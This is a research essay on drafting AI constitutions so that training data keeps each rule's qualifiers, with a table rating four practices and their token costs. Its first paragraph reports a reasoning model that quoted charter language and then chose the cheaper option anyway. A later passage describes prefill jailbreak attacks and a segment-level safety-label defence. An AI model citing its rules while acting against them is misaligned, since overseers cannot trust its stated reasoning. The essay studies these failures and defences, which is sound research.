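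A separate test used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons before it answers. The model sometimes used the charter to narrow its options, quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Asking a model to recite an exception is therefore a poor test of whether it will apply it. These experiments mostly used one training run per condition and simple fictional tasks, but the drop from 90 to 13 percent is too large to dismiss easily.

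### Four drafting practices

An author can reduce the distance between rules and their qualifiers in several ways. The table rates the evidence that each practice would help a model learn from a constitution. The overhead figures are illustrative and assume a 35,000-token document.

| Practice | Evidence | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Restate qualifiers beside each rule | Indirectly supported | 3,000 tokens (9%) for 30 tokens beside each of 100 rules |
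| Make passages self-contained | Conjectural | 4,000 tokens (11%) for 20 tokens in each of 200 passages |
| Repeat a label in each training window | Indirectly supported | 240 tokens (0.7%) for eight more copies of a 30-token note |
| Add worked cases | Tested | 6,000 tokens (17%) for 20 cases of 300 tokens |

Korbak and colleagues found that labels on sentences worked better than labels on documents, which supports restating qualifiers. But moving titles closer to facts barely improved citation in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Disclaimers also failed to prevent belief in plausible claims, even in documents of about 500 tokens.

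Writing a limit into each rule may work better than stating it in a disclaimer at the top of the document. In "A general-access model should decline this request", the limit is part of the rule the model learns to predict, and it comes before the action it limits. A note at the top saying that all the rules concern general-access models leaves the wording of each rule unchanged. Researchers could test this directly by training separate models on the two versions and then asking them about a specialised model.

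Self-contained passages would help most when a pipeline splits the constitution before generating data. Article 3 of the shipping charter could read "among crews with the required skill and fewer than three runs this week" instead of "among the qualifying crews". A language model given only Article 3 could then write better examples. Maini and colleagues followed a similar rule when they rewrote text sentence by sentence, but they did not test it separately.

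A label repeated in each window, as in Fan and colleagues' pretraining runs, may still go unused. *Beyond Safe Data* offers indirect support for frequent labels. In an artificial world of medical facts, the researchers removed explicit instructions for causing harm from the training data. Attacks that supplied the first words of the model's answer still succeeded 30.6 percent of the time. Adding a safety verdict after each short segment reduced this to 7.6 percent, with no loss of accuracy on safe questions. The experiment compared verdicts with no verdicts, so it doesn't show how often a label needs to appear. Repetition matters less for developers whose windows hold the whole constitution.

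Worked cases have the most direct support, because Baines and colleagues removed them and measured the loss. But they studied thousands of generated documents, and a few cases in the constitution itself might have much less effect unless the pipeline expands them into training data. The most useful cases would be ones where the qualifier changes the answer, because a model can get other cases right without learning the qualifier. For the scope note, a pair of cases could give the same request to a general-access model and a specialised one, with a different correct response for each.

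Added text also makes a constitution harder to maintain. If an author revises an exception in one place and misses another, the constitution will state two different rules, and the pipeline may generate thousands of examples from the outdated one. Keeping one master copy of each qualifier and inserting it automatically would reduce this risk.

Training on the added tokens usually takes little compute compared with generating them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections made up 0.55 percent of the training tokens, but writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model. The generator had the full constitution in its prompt for each of the 51.4 million reflections. A longer constitution would therefore use more memory and compute on every request, though storing the processed prompt for reuse can avoid much of the repeated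 work.
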